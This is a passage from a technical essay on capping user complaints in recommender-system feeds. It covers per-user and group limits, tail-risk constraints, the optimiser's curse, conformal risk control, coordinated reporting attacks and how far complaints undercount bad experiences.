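In the two-user example with no limit, A accounts for 40% of expected complaints (0.020 of 0.050). When R is 0.030, B's expected complaints fall from 0.030 to 0.010 and A's stay the same, so A's share rises to 67%. At R = 0.025 it reaches 80%. The system does not change A's feed because avoiding one of A's complaints loses 6.25 units of engagement, compared with 1.2 for one of B's.

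A is no worse off here than with no limit, but can be worse off than under an existing feed. The feed that shows each item half the time causes 0.012 expected complaints from A and 0.0175 from B. The best plan with the same total expected complaints raises engagement by 8% and cuts B's complaints to 0.0095, but raises A's by two-thirds, to 0.020. A company that checked only the totals would see more engagement and no extra complaints. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) addresses the general problem that a policy that is best on average can be worse than an alternative for particular people. It defines harm for each individual by comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

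The company could instead cap each user's expected complaints at 0.015. If A sees item 1 with probability s, A reaches the cap when 0.020s + 0.004(1 − s) = 0.015, so s is 0.6875. The same calculation for B gives 0.4. Engagement is then 0.269 from A and 0.232 from B.

| Rule | A's complaints | B's complaints | Total complaints | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.550 |
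| Total of at most 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.526 |
| At most 0.015 per user | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.501 |

The cap moves 0.005 expected complaints from A to B. Each complaint moved lowers engagement by 6.25 − 1.2 = 5.05 units, so the cap lowers it by about 0.025, or 5%.

### A separate limit for a group

Basu and colleagues show how to add a second limit for some of the users, with English speakers as their example. The total over all users still has to stay within R, and the total over English speakers also has to stay within a smaller number, R_En. A complaint from an English speaker counts towards both limits, so it carries both prices:

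- Score for an English speaker: p_ui − (μ + μ_En) r_ui
- Score for anyone else: p_ui − μ r_ui

Suppose A speaks English and B doesn't, with the overall limit R at 0.030 and the limit for English speakers R_En at 0.015. The plan is the same as with a limit of 0.015 on each user. The multiplier on the overall limit is 1.2 and the multiplier on the English speakers' limit is 5.05, which add up to the 6.25 needed to change A's feed.

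B's expected complaints rise from 0.010 to 0.015 in this plan, although nobody chose to give B a worse feed. The group limit frees part of the total allowed complaints, and the system uses that part where it increases engagement. To protect A without raising B's complaints, the company would also have to lower R to 0.025, which would reduce engagement to about 0.495.

Complaints can be as concentrated within a group as they were in the whole population. Under a limit for English speakers, a few of them could still account for most of the group's complaints. Smaller groups reduce this problem but make the shadow prices harder to estimate, since each price then depends on fewer people. Basu and colleagues propose keeping a group's price calculated in advance if its likely error is small and solving the group's problem again at each visit would take a long time. Their test case divides 1,024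 users into halves, quarters and so on down to individuals, with a constraint at every level. Keeping the advance prices for only the first level leaves two problems of 512 users each to solve later, and keeping them for one more level leaves four problems of 256.

### Limits for one user at a time

The simplest personal limit is on quantity. In one version of the model, user u receives at most K_u messages of any type. This cap has its own multiplier, ν_u, which the system subtracts from the score of every message for that user. The messages stay in the same order, but the user receives fewer of them. If the user would have received fewer than K_u anyway, ν_u is zero. When the cap covers only one type of item, such as advertisements, the system subtracts ν_u only from the scores of that type, so other items can move above them in the ranking.

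A cap on quantity limits complaints only indirectly. Someone who gets at most three messages, each with a complaint probability of at most 0.02, can't have more than 0.06 expected complaints. To limit complaints directly, the company can add a constraint for each user:

Σ x_ui r_ui ≤ c_u, over all items for user u

Each user whose cap binds has a personal multiplier, μ_u, and the score becomes p_ui − (μ + μ_u) r_ui. With a total limit of 0.030 and a cap of 0.015 per user, μ_u is 5.05 for user A and zero for user B.

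With a separate limit for each user, a network with 100 million users would have 100 million constraints, but each would involve only one user's serving probabilities. The system can therefore apply a user's limit in the projection when that user visits, as it would a maximum number of advertisements, without storing a Lagrange multiplier for each user. A group limit can't be applied separately to each user because the members share it.

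The company has to include the caps when it calculates μ. In the version of the example with a squared term, μ was 4.4. If the company kept that value and added caps of 0.015, A's complaints would fall to 0.015 while B's stayed at 0.010. A sixth of the total limit would go unused, and the company would be more cautious with B's feed than it intended.

Some caps are also impossible to meet. In the example, B has at least a 0.005 chance of complaining about every item, so no plan meets a cap of 0.004. A large population will include people who dislike nearly everything on offer, and the system needs a fallback for them, such as showing the items they are least likely to complain about or leaving slots empty.

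The period a cap covers also matters, because a cap of 0.015 per visit allows 0.075 expected complaints a week for someone who visits five times and 1.5 for someone who visits a hundred times. Basu and colleagues mention heavy users as a group that might need its own complaint rate. A weekly cap would protect heavy users more, but it would further restrict what their feeds could show on every visit.

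### Protecting the most exposed

A company may care more about the most affected users than about equal treatment. Suppose 95 users have 0.01 expected complaints each and five have 0.20 each, for a total of 1.95. The system could meet a total limit of 1.5 by halving the expected complaints of the 95 and doing nothing for the five. Limiting the average among the five most affected users to 0.10 would rule out that plan.

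This kind of average over the worst cases has a name in finance and statistics, conditional value at risk. It fits into the linear program with one extra unknown, a cut-off t:

t + (1/k) Σ max(0, C_u − t) ≤ H, over all users

Here C_u is the expected number of complaints from user u, k is the number of users in the protected top group, and H is the highest average allowed in that group. At the best t, the left side equals the average among the k most affected users. Only complaints from users above the cut-off t carry an extra penalty. The company needs two more numbers in advance, the cut-off and the penalty. But the rule is looser than a personal cap, because an average of 0.10 among five users allows one of them to have 0.30 expected complaints if the other four have 0.05 each.

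Singh, Halpern and colleagues applied the idea to recommendations over time in *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone*, presented at the 2020 FAccTRec workshop. They were concerned about content that is harmless in small amounts or to most people. For example, a steady stream of diet videos could hurt someone with an eating disorder. According to the survey *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), they ranked users' viewing sequences by the proportion of "unhealthy" items, took the average proportion in the most exposed group, and penalised the recommender for it during training. Cunningham and colleagues describe the work as a change to YouTube's recommender that targeted the 5% of users with the most exposure, but the 2022 survey contains no mention of deployment.

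The method reduced the unhealthy share both for the most exposed users and on average, but this result does not show how much the protection reduced engagement. In an older advertising experiment, reported in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), protecting against the worst outcomes improved the worst cases but lowered the average reward, which was based on clicks.

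*First, do no harm* (2026) proposes RankAid, a re-ranker that penalises harmful content more heavily as a user's estimated vulnerability rises from 0 to 1. In a simulated crisis, about 10% of the content in an ordinary recommender's top ten was harmful throughout. RankAid removed all harmful content as the crisis deepened and added therapeutic content. The simulation supplied the vulnerability score directly, but a real system would have to infer this sensitive information from users' behaviour. If it failed to detect that someone was in crisis, that person would get the ordinary feed.

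### When some people complain more than others

All the limits on complaints so far count what people report, and some people report far more often than others. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, analysed a month of data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. About 29% of users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once. Of these, 60% did so for fewer than one video in a thousand, while 3.9% did so for at least one in a hundred.

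Suppose item 1 annoys each of two users, C and D, on 20% of showings, and item 2 annoys each of them on 5%. Both have a 0.25 chance of engaging with item 1 and a 0.22 chance of engaging with item 2. But C complains about one annoyance in ten, and D about one in a hundred.

| User | Complaint probability, item 1 | Complaint probability, item 2 | Engagement lost per complaint avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
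| C | 0.020 | 0.0050 | 2 |
| D | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 20 |

At any penalty per complaint between 2 and 20, C sees item 2 and D sees item 1. D gets the more annoying feed only because D is less likely to complain. A personal cap of 0.015 expected complaints doesn't help D, who is already far below it.

The company could divide each user's complaint probabilities by an estimate of how readily that user complains. C and D would then get the same feed. But there is little data for making that estimate. In the Kuaishou figures, 71% of users made no complaint in a month, which could mean that they were content or that they were reluctant to press the button.

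Frequent complainers also affect other people's feeds. Their complaints use up more of a shared limit, which raises the penalty on predicted complaints for every user. They supply most of the examples from which a model learns what annoys people, so if their tastes are unusual, the model's predictions for other users will reflect those tastes.

### Coordinated complaints

Cunningham and colleagues write that users often file reports and block accounts to change what others see. They cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who did so to help themselves or a cause.

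One way for a group to suppress a creator's posts in a complaint-limited feed is to complain about them. Suppose a post has an engagement probability of 0.25 and has drawn 50 complaints in 10,000 impressions. With a weight of 5 on complaints, it scores 0.25 − (5 × 0.005) = 0.225, ahead of a rival post at 0.21. If the model simply uses the post's average complaint rate, complaints from 50 more people would double that rate and lower the score to 0.20, putting the post below its rival for everyone with similar predictions.

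The other way is to raise the shared price. In the earlier example, where the price adjusts every hour, each complaint above the target added 0.01 to it. A hundred coordinated complaints in one hour would raise the price from 4.4 to 5.4. That would be enough to stop all 100,000 users like B from seeing item 1, whichever items the complaints were about.

*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar attack on a system that filters out items with a high predicted chance of a "Not Interested" press. The system sets one threshold for everyone, using past feedback to keep the average share of unwanted items below a target. In simulations with Kuaishou data, 40 coordinated users, about 1% of the total, reported at most 1% of the items they saw. In the worst case, this cut a standard measure of ranking quality for other users by 20%. The guarantee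 on that average still held, but the attack made the filter stricter than necessary, so the other users lost items they would have liked.

The attackers couldn't suppress a chosen group of items. But in these experiments the recommender stayed fixed and only the threshold changed, so reports about a creator didn't affect the predictions for that creator's posts. A feed that retrains its complaint model on new reports lacks that protection.

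### What the defences cost honest users

The platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop described several defences. Some cap how much one user's complaints can count, or normalise them. They have also explored giving each user a trust score, which helps decide whether a complaint should lower a post's ranking immediately or go to a human reviewer. The scores can also help identify "brigaders", people who coordinate to push posts up or down.

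Each defence can hurt people who complain in good faith. If only five reports a day count, someone who receives forty abusive replies in a day cannot effectively report thirty-five of them. Normalising by a user's usual complaint rate gives less weight to people who complain often, including those who do so because they are often harassed. A trust score that rises when reviewers uphold a user's reports will penalise people whose language or situation the reviewers do not understand well.

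Another option is to give more weight to complaints from people who have little in common. Facebook found in 2022 that negative reactions from a diverse set of users, added up for each account, identified low-quality content well. Coordinated groups would find diverse complaints harder to fake, but an insult that only members of a small minority recognise may never draw them.

The company can avoid much of this harm by separating a complaint's effect on the complainer from its effect on others. A user who presses "not interested" can hardly be wrong about their own taste, so a low trust score is no reason to keep showing them similar posts. The defences are needed only where the complaint changes the shared price or the predictions for other people. De Toni and colleagues took a step in this direction against the coordinated attack by setting a separate threshold for each user, which reduced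 the attackers' influence on everyone else.

### Efficiency or equal protection

The main argument for a total limit is that it can achieve the same engagement with fewer complaints, so someone who wanted as few annoyed users as possible would choose it. In the two-user example, a cap of 0.015 on each user gives engagement of 0.501 and 0.030 expected complaints. A total limit could reach the same engagement with about 0.022 expected complaints, 0.017 from A and 0.005 from B. Compared with the caps, A would have 13% more complaints and B would have two-thirds fewer.

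This argument treats complaints as interchangeable, so ten from one person count the same as one each from ten people. If the tenth annoying post in a week does more damage than the first, the total understates the harm to a person who sees all ten. A total limit also gives the least protection to people who are strongly drawn to the items that annoy them, because preventing each of their complaints loses the most engagement. A is one of these people, and whether this is fair to A depends on whether the extra engagement is good for A or only for the company.

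A complaint limit for a single user works more like a right. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* argues that adding up preferences may not be enough, and that it may be important to encode rights that other people's preferences can't override. A single-user limit protects that user in the same way, however much it reduces engagement.

But it isn't obvious what users should have equal amounts of. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg divide each user's utility by the most that user could get, then measure fairness by the worst-off user's share. If engagement stands in for utility, the total limit gives A 100% of the maximum and B 90.4%, while the caps give A 89.6% and B 92.8%. The worst-off user does slightly better under the total limit, so a rule that equalises complaints is slightly less fair by this measure.

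Equalising can also make some people worse off without doing much for anyone else. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* questions methods that make recommendations worse for well-served users just to close a gap. In the example, the caps raise B's expected complaints by half, and B gains only 0.006 in engagement.

How much engagement is lost by protecting users equally depends on how users differ. Greenwood and colleagues studied a different constraint, a guaranteed minimum for every item, and proved in a model with two opposite types of user that users lose least from it when the population is evenly mixed. The same reasoning should partly apply to complaints. If different things annoy different people, the system can usually find each person something engaging that doesn't annoy them, but if the most engaging items annoy nearly everyone, strict caps will greatly reduce engagement.

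They also warn about new users, whose tastes a platform has to guess. It tends to assume average tastes, which look like weak preferences, so an optimiser that has to meet a shared constraint may give these users the items nobody else wants. In their prototype for recommending research papers, the constraint didn't make this problem worse on average. A cap on a new user's complaints would have the same weakness, because the platform would also have to guess how likely that user is to complain.

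A company can combine a total limit with a looser cap on each user. With a total limit of 0.030 and a cap of 0.018 on each user, A would see item 1 on 87.5% of visits and engagement would be about 0.516, so the cap would reduce engagement by two-fifths as much as a cap of 0.015 would. In a large population, a company could set the cap high enough to bind only for the few users with the most expected complaints and let the total limit govern the rest. That would give up some engagement to prevent the worst cases, without forcing everyone else's complaints towards the same level.

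## Keeping to the limit when complaint probabilities are estimates

A limit applies to predicted complaints, whether it covers one user, a group or everyone. The optimisation keeps Σ x_ui r_ui within R, but each r_ui is a model's estimate and may differ from the true complaint rate. Even with exact estimates, the number of complaints would vary from day to day, and calculating the limit's shadow price from a sample adds another error. Errors in the estimates can be more serious because they can push complaints over the limit every day.

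This can happen for three reasons. The model may be wrong on average, the optimiser may favour items whose complaint probabilities the model happens to underestimate, or users and items may change after training.

### When predictions are wrong on average

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) defines the calibration of an advertising model as its average predicted click rate divided by the true click rate. The same ratio works for complaints. If a model predicts a complaint rate of 0.008 and the true rate is 0.010, the ratio is 0.8. If every estimate is 20% too low, a plan with exactly R predicted complaints will cause 1.25R real ones. Dividing every estimate by 0.8 corrects this error.

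Keeping to the limit is harder when the errors differ between kinds of item. Suppose videos and text posts both have a true complaint probability of 0.010, but the model predicts 0.006 for videos and 0.014 for text posts. In a feed with equal numbers of each, the average prediction is correct. When the limit binds, however, the system replaces text posts with videos. If videos grow to 90% of the feed, the model predicts 0.0068 complaints per impression, but the true rate is still 0.010, which is 47% higher. The company therefore needs to check calibration separately for each kind of item.

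A well-calibrated model can also be of little use. If it gave every item the average complaint probability, its predictions would be right on average but wouldn't show which items to avoid. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulation study of coordinated content, includes a click model with a similar weakness. Its predictions differed from actual click rates by only about 0.08 percentage points on average, but it gave a clicked item a higher probability than an unclicked one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A complaint model like this could keep total complaints near the limit, but it would remove many harmless items.

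### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a user could see any of ten items, all with the same engagement probability and a true complaint probability of 0.010. The model's estimates of the complaint probability have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.003. The system picks the item with the lowest estimate.

The lowest of ten such estimates is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, so the predicted complaint probability is 0.010 − (1.54 × 0.003) = 0.0054. The chosen item's true complaint probability is still 0.010, so complaints are about 86% higher than predicted.

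*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem and showed that when people choose the option with the best estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Having more users doesn't remove the error. With 100,000 users who each have ten such items of their own, the model would predict about 538 complaints and the feed would get about 1,000. Random errors usually cancel out in a large total, but here the system tends to choose items whose complaint probabilities are underestimated for every user.

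More candidates make it worse:

| Items to choose from | Average prediction for the chosen item | Real complaints above prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0075 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.0054 | 86% |
| 30 | 0.0039 | 158% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 304% |

Ten equally annoying items are a severe case. If one item had a true complaint probability of 0.005 and the rest had 0.020, the system would nearly always pick that item, and its estimate would be about right on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations that the disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart.

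The size of the error also depends on μ, the weight on complaints. The system ranks items by p_ui − μ r_ui, so a higher μ gives errors in r_ui more influence over which item it chooses. Suppose the ten engagement estimates also have independent errors, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Complaints would then exceed the prediction by about 7% when μ is 1, 38% when μ is 5 and 78% when μ is 20. A stricter limit raises μ, which makes the predicted complaint total less reliable. Engagement would also fall short of its prediction, by about 0.025 per impression when μ is 5, because the system favours items whose engagement it overestimates.

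An ordinary calibration check can miss this because the average prediction across the ten items is correct. The gap appears only among the items the system chooses to show. Fan and colleagues call the equivalent problem in advertising "maximization bias" and correct for it using the variance of the predictions.

The same bias affects the experiments a company might use to check its feed. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments selected for launch often have inflated estimates of their effects. If a company tests ten changes and launches the one that seemed to cut complaints most, the real cut will probably be smaller than the measured one.

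### Shrinkage, safety margins and exploration

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in this case means moving each one towards the average. This is called shrinkage. If the true complaint probabilities vary between items with a standard deviation of τ, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the adjusted estimate is:

average + τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − average)

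In the ten-item example, all the items have the same true complaint probability, so τ is zero and every estimate becomes 0.010, which is correct. If τ were 0.004, the multiplier would be 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64, and an estimate of 0.0054 would become about 0.0071.

Shrinkage can also change which item the system picks, because it moves uncertain estimates further towards the average. Suppose a new post has had no complaints in 100 impressions, while an older one has a complaint rate of 0.008 over 100,000. With an average of 0.010 and τ at 0.004, the new post's adjusted estimate is about 0.0086, while the older post's stays at 0.0080 and is now the lower of the two. The method works only if the average and τ are about right for the items being estimated. A new kind of post that annoys people far more than the usual ones would get too low an estimate.

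A safety margin is simpler. If complaints usually exceed predictions by 25%, the company can give the optimiser a limit of R ÷ 1.25. But the tighter limit raises the penalty on each predicted complaint, which can increase the excess, so the company has to measure the excess again. The margin can also vary by item. For example, the company can add one standard deviation to each item's complaint estimate. This makes the system less likely to show items with little data, but a new item may then never get enough impressions to establish that it is harmless.

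Exploration deals with that problem by showing some items at random to collect better data. If the estimates are observed complaint rates, a standard deviation of 0.003 corresponds to about 1,100 impressions per item. Quadrupling the impressions to 4,400 would halve the standard deviation, and the excess in the ten-item example would fall from 86% to 30%. That takes 33,000 more impressions across the ten items, which would draw about 330 complaints. A company has to count those complaints towards its limit too, and the users who see the random items get worse recommendations so that everyone else's feed can improve.

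### When users or items change

None of these adjustments helps if the true probabilities change after training. If an election makes people 20% more likely to complain about everything, complaints will run 20% over the prediction, even if the model was perfect last month. Enforcing the limit can also change the probabilities, because a feed with fewer irritating posts may make people less tolerant of the ones that remain.

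*CARE*, a method for adjusting recommendations while a system is running, monitors users' behaviour and recalculates its threshold when it detects a change. This shortens the period in which the system relies on old data, but CARE can detect a change only after some users have responded differently.

Random traffic can help a company tell the three causes apart. Suppose the model began well calibrated, with real complaints matching predictions on randomly shown items held out from the training period. This week, complaints are 10% above the prediction on random items and 60% above it on the items the optimiser chose. The 10% excess suggests that something has changed since training. Selection probably accounts for most of the further 45% on the chosen items (1.6 ÷ 1.1 = 1.45). Retraining the model would fix the 10% excess but could leave the further 45% almost as large.

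### Conformal risk control

A company can also leave the estimates as they are and use real complaints to decide how strict a filter has to be. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed the general method, and De Toni and colleagues applied it to recommendations in their 2025 study of Kuaishou. They start with any trained recommender that gives each item a score, then proceed as follows:

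1. Set aside a calibration set of users whose responses the model didn't train on.
2. For each possible threshold λ, remove the items that score below it, rank the rest and keep the top k.
3. Find the share of each calibration user's list that the user flagged as unwanted, and average these shares to get R̂(λ).
4. With n users in the calibration set and a target share of α, choose the lowest threshold that satisfies n/(n+1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

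The expected share of flagged items in a new user's list is then at most α. The 1/(n+1) term allows for the worst case, in which the new user flags everything. With 1,000 calibration users and a target of 1%, the average share in the calibration set has to be about 0.9% or less. With fewer than 99 users, no threshold can pass the test at that target. Complaints are rare, so a useful target will often be much lower, and a target of one flagged item in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 users.

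The guarantee doesn't require accurate predictions. If the filter tends to keep items whose risk the model underestimates, users' flags on those items raise R̂(λ), and the threshold goes up. A poor model therefore leads to a stricter filter that removes more harmless items.

But the theorem does have conditions:

- New users must resemble the calibration users, as if someone had drawn them all from the same pool in random order. A change in tastes breaks this condition.
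- Raising the threshold must never increase the flagged share of any user's list.
- At the strictest threshold, every user's flagged share must be within the target. An empty list meets this condition if it counts as zero.
- The flagged share must have a fixed maximum, which it does, since it can't exceed 100%. There is also a technical condition on how the share jumps as the threshold changes.

Removing items can increase the flagged share of a list, even though it can't increase the number of flagged items. If a user flags one item in a list of 20, the share is 5%. If the filter then removes a harmless item without replacing it, the share rises to 1 in 19, or 5.3%. The condition about raising the threshold may therefore fail, although De Toni and colleagues argue that removing items can't increase the share.

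Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the real share can exceed the target by almost any amount. Their fix, which De Toni and colleagues mention in a footnote, counts each user's share at a given threshold as the highest share at that threshold or any stricter one. This can be very cautious. If a user flagged the item with the highest score, a strict enough filter would leave only that item, so the fix would count the user's share as 100% at every looser threshold too. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers an alternative whose guarantee depends on how stable the algorithm is, or roughly how little its result depends on any single observation.

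### The experiment on Kuaishou data

De Toni and colleagues tested the method on KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, using 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than three million interactions. One model scored the videos for filtering, another ranked the remaining ones by predicted watch time, and each user got a list of 20. One version of the filter only removed risky videos, while the other replaced them with videos that the user had already seen and not flagged.

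Both versions kept the flagged share at or below the target for all four filtering models tested. Removal usually reduced the share more than necessary. It also sharply lowered nDCG, a measure of how well a list puts the most relevant items near the top, because the lists ran short of videos. Replacement lowered nDCG less, though nDCG still fell as the target became stricter. Both versions left out relevant videos that the user hadn't seen. The filter could eliminate flagged videos completely only by removing or replacing every video.

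Replacing videos with ones the user had already seen worked only when those older videos were safe. When De Toni and colleagues allowed any previously seen video that the user hadn't flagged, the flagged share exceeded the target, because some people flag a video only on the second viewing. Allowing only videos that the user had at least partly watched the first time brought the share back within the target. Requiring the user to have watched half or all of the video left fewer replacements, and the results moved closer to those of simple removal.

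The two filtering models trained on both positive and negative feedback had to replace more videos than the two trained on positive feedback alone. De Toni and colleagues suggest that flags were too rare for the models to learn much from them. Even a company that records every complaint may therefore find it hard to build an accurate complaint model.

At least when the target was strict, people who flagged fewer than one video in a thousand got a larger reduction than it required, because frequent reporters had pushed up the threshold that everyone shared. Suppose the target is 0.2%, and 1% of the calibration users flag 10% of what they see. Those users alone add 0.1 percentage points to the average, which is half the target, even if they all act in good faith.

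### Follow-up work

In their 2026 paper on coordinated reporting, De Toni and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each user from that user's history. In a simulation of the strongest attack, this raised nDCG for other users by as much as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and cut the number of repeated videos by about 99% compared with a shared threshold. However, the method needs a lot of data from each user, because the 1/(n+1) term now depends on one person's records. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 records, and that person's tastes have to stay the same throughout.

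The original study used one dataset. According to *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations*, a journal version adds data from a music-streaming service, where users can mark songs they dislike, and again finds that the method can control unwanted recommendations.

*Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach to limit harm from changes to an existing recommender. The system sends users either the old list or a changed one, and calibration determines the probability of sending the changed list. The limit applies to the average loss among users, and other users' gains do not offset that loss.

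The new method uses more information about the size of each loss than a simpler method, which uses only the total. Suppose there are two calibration users and the limit is 0.4. If one user loses everything and the other loses nothing, the system can send the changed list 60% of the time. If each loses half, it can send the list 70% of the time, while the simpler method would still allow only 60%. Across six datasets, including two from Kuaishou, the new method improved recommendations more than the simpler one. The average loss rose from 0.0111 to 0.0125, still below the limit of 0.02.

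### An average share and an expected total

Basu and colleagues' allocation model limits the expected number of complaints if the estimated complaint probabilities are accurate. Conformal risk control doesn't need accurate estimates, but it limits only the average complaint rate. Under any limit on the rate, total complaints can still grow as people use the feed more.

The average share of items flagged per user can also differ from the overall share when lists vary in length. If one user flags one item out of two and another flags one out of 20, the average share is 27.5%, but together they flagged about 9% of the items shown.

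The threshold method also usually loses more engagement, because it filters by one score and doesn't compare how much engagement each removal would lose. In the two-user example with R at 0.030, if B has only a 0.05 chance of engaging with item 2, the allocation model switches A to item 2 first and then shows B item 2 on 16% of visits, for engagement of 0.418. A filter based on complaint probability has to remove item 1 for B, who is more likely than A to complain about it. Complaints then fall to 0.025, but engagement falls to 0.35.

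A company could combine the methods by calculating a plan for each of several complaint penalties, then using real complaints from a calibration set to choose among the plans. This would keep the allocation model's weighing of engagement against complaints without relying on its predicted complaint total. However, raising the penalty is certain to reduce predicted complaints but not necessarily real ones. If the model is wrong about which of two items is less likely to draw a complaint, a higher penalty can increase a user's real complaints, so the company would need one of the fixes for a complaint share that sometimes rises.

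Neither guarantee protects any particular user. The average flagged share is 1% if 99 users flag nothing and one flags everything, and an expected total can be just as concentrated in a few users.

Neither method guarantees that complaints will stay within the limit on a given day. The conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and a company usually has only one. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target error of 10% and repeated the procedure with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average error was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the target.

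Both methods also depend on which items users have seen. Qiao and colleagues point out that their tests use only recorded feedback and can't show how people would respond to items without any. A larger calibration set from the same feed would add little information about those responses.

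## What complaints measure and what they miss

Even a perfectly accurate complaint model would predict only whether users will complain. Most people who have a bad experience with a post never complain, and the share who do depends on the design of the app as well as the posts.

### From a bad experience to a complaint

A user who has a bad experience files a complaint only if they notice that something is wrong, decide that complaining is worth the effort, find the right button and complete the process. Complaint counts therefore miss every bad experience where the user stops before the last step.

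| Step | Share who get through it | People left | Why the share might fall without less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 80% | 8,000 | Scam advertisements become more convincing |
| Decide to complain | 10% | 800 | Earlier complaints made no difference |
| Find the tool | 50% | 400 | A redesign moves the button into a menu |
| Complete the process | 50% | 200 | The form asks for more information |

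Only 2% of the bad experiences lead to a complaint. Halving any one of the four shares would cut complaints to 100 without reducing the number of bad experiences.

Complaints can also rise without an increase in harm, if more people use the controls for making them. On most of the platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, no more than a few percent of users use any control other than the follow button. Some platforms have tried prompting people to use the controls or putting the controls on every item, and one found that such measures could raise participation as much as tenfold.

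The complaint probability in the allocation model is therefore a product of two other probabilities:

r_ui = h_ui × c_ui

Here h_ui is the chance that item i gives user u a bad experience, and c_ui is the chance that the bad experience leads to a complaint. This leaves out complaints from people who had no bad experience, such as those trying to suppress a rival's posts. If c_ui were 2% for every user and item, a limit of 200 complaints would be the same as a limit of 10,000 bad experiences, so the undercount wouldn't change which plan the system chooses.

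But c_ui differs between kinds of item. Suppose a stale joke annoys 5% of viewers, and 4% of those complain. A video that makes people feel worse about their bodies upsets 20% of viewers, but only 0.5% of those complain, perhaps because the video breaks no rule. The joke's complaint probability is 0.002 and the video's is 0.001, so if the two are equally engaging, a feed with a binding limit on complaints will rank the video higher. Replacing a million showings of the joke with the video would cut complaints from 2,000 to 1,000 but raise bad experiences from 50,000 to 200,000.

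### How much goes unreported

The best-known figures come from an internal survey that Arturo Bejar described in an October 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, now public in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023). Bejar, a former engineering director at Facebook, had returned to the company in 2019 as a consultant on well-being at Instagram. In the survey, 51% of Instagram users said they had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. Of those, 1% reported it, and Instagram took the content down in 2% of the reported cases. Out of every million users, 510,000 had a bad experience, 5,100 reported one and about 100 got something removed.

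The 1% covers only reports, which take more effort than other complaints, so some of the other 99% may have hidden the post or blocked the person. The survey also asked about experiences that a report could hardly fix, such as feeling worse after comparing oneself with others. Some figures in the email were also too high. The email put the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted advances that week at 24.4%, which researchers later corrected to 13%. According to Bejar's notes on the documents, the error affected the breakdown by age, but the figures for all users were accurate.

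People also rarely use complaint tools that take less effort than a report. In the Kuaishou data from De Toni and colleagues, most users made no complaint in a month, and most of the rest flagged fewer than one video in a thousand. Those who complained watched a median of 4,623 videos that month, so at that rate a typical complainer made at most four complaints. De Toni and colleagues suggest the rate is low partly because "Do not recommend" and "Report" both take several taps, while skipping a video takes one swipe.

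The same data contain direct evidence of bad experiences that went unreported. Almost 9% of these users flagged a video that they hadn't flagged when it was first shown to them. The first time, they watched for half a second on average, and in at least three-quarters of cases they didn't watch at all. The second time, they watched for about 11 seconds on average, before or after flagging it. Since only 2.6% of the videos people watched were repeats, there must be many more skipped videos that users would have flagged if they had stayed to watch.

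Watch time doesn't reliably show which videos users didn't want. De Toni and colleagues found that flagged and unflagged videos had similar distributions of watch time, with one peak near zero and another near the full length of the video. They propose treating very short views as an early sign of unwanted content. But if short views are about as common among unflagged videos as among flagged ones, a short view on its own is weak evidence that the video was unwanted. A long view also isn't evidence that the user was happy with the video.

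According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2022 internal analysis at Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. A complaint model therefore has about one example to learn from for every 200 that a model of positive reactions has. The ratio doesn't show how much harm goes unreported, because people may like most of what they see.

### Why complaints are still useful

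Facebook tested whether such a sparse signal could improve the feed. It trained a model called p(dislike) on "lightweight negative feedback", such as taps on the X in the corner of a post, and used the predictions in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report these changes compared with a control group:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Users say posts are worth their time | +3.3% |
| Users say posts help them understand political issues | +3.9% |
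| Users say posts lead to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" | −8% to −10% |

In the test, people tapped the X less often and survey answers improved. The drop in taps alone would have proved little, since the model was built to predict those taps. But the survey is a separate measure, so taps on the X must carry information about what people value in a feed, including people who never tap it. The evidence is a summary of one internal test, though, and it doesn't include how much engagement Facebook gave up.

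Even rare complaints can be measured fairly precisely on a platform of this size. If a kind of post gets ten million impressions and one complaint per 10,000, the company has 1,000 complaints, enough to estimate the rate to within about 3%. More data reduces this sampling error, but it doesn't address the difference between the joke and the body-image video.

Complaints can also reveal harm that moderators would miss. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, Bejar recalled that well over 90% of the issues people reported to Facebook didn't break its rules. In half of the cases teenagers described as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to outsiders. These reports are valid data for a complaint limit, even though a moderation team could reasonably regard most of them as false alarms, because r_ui is supposed to reflect how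 the user responds to the item, whether or not it breaks a rule.

### Meeting the limit by making complaints harder

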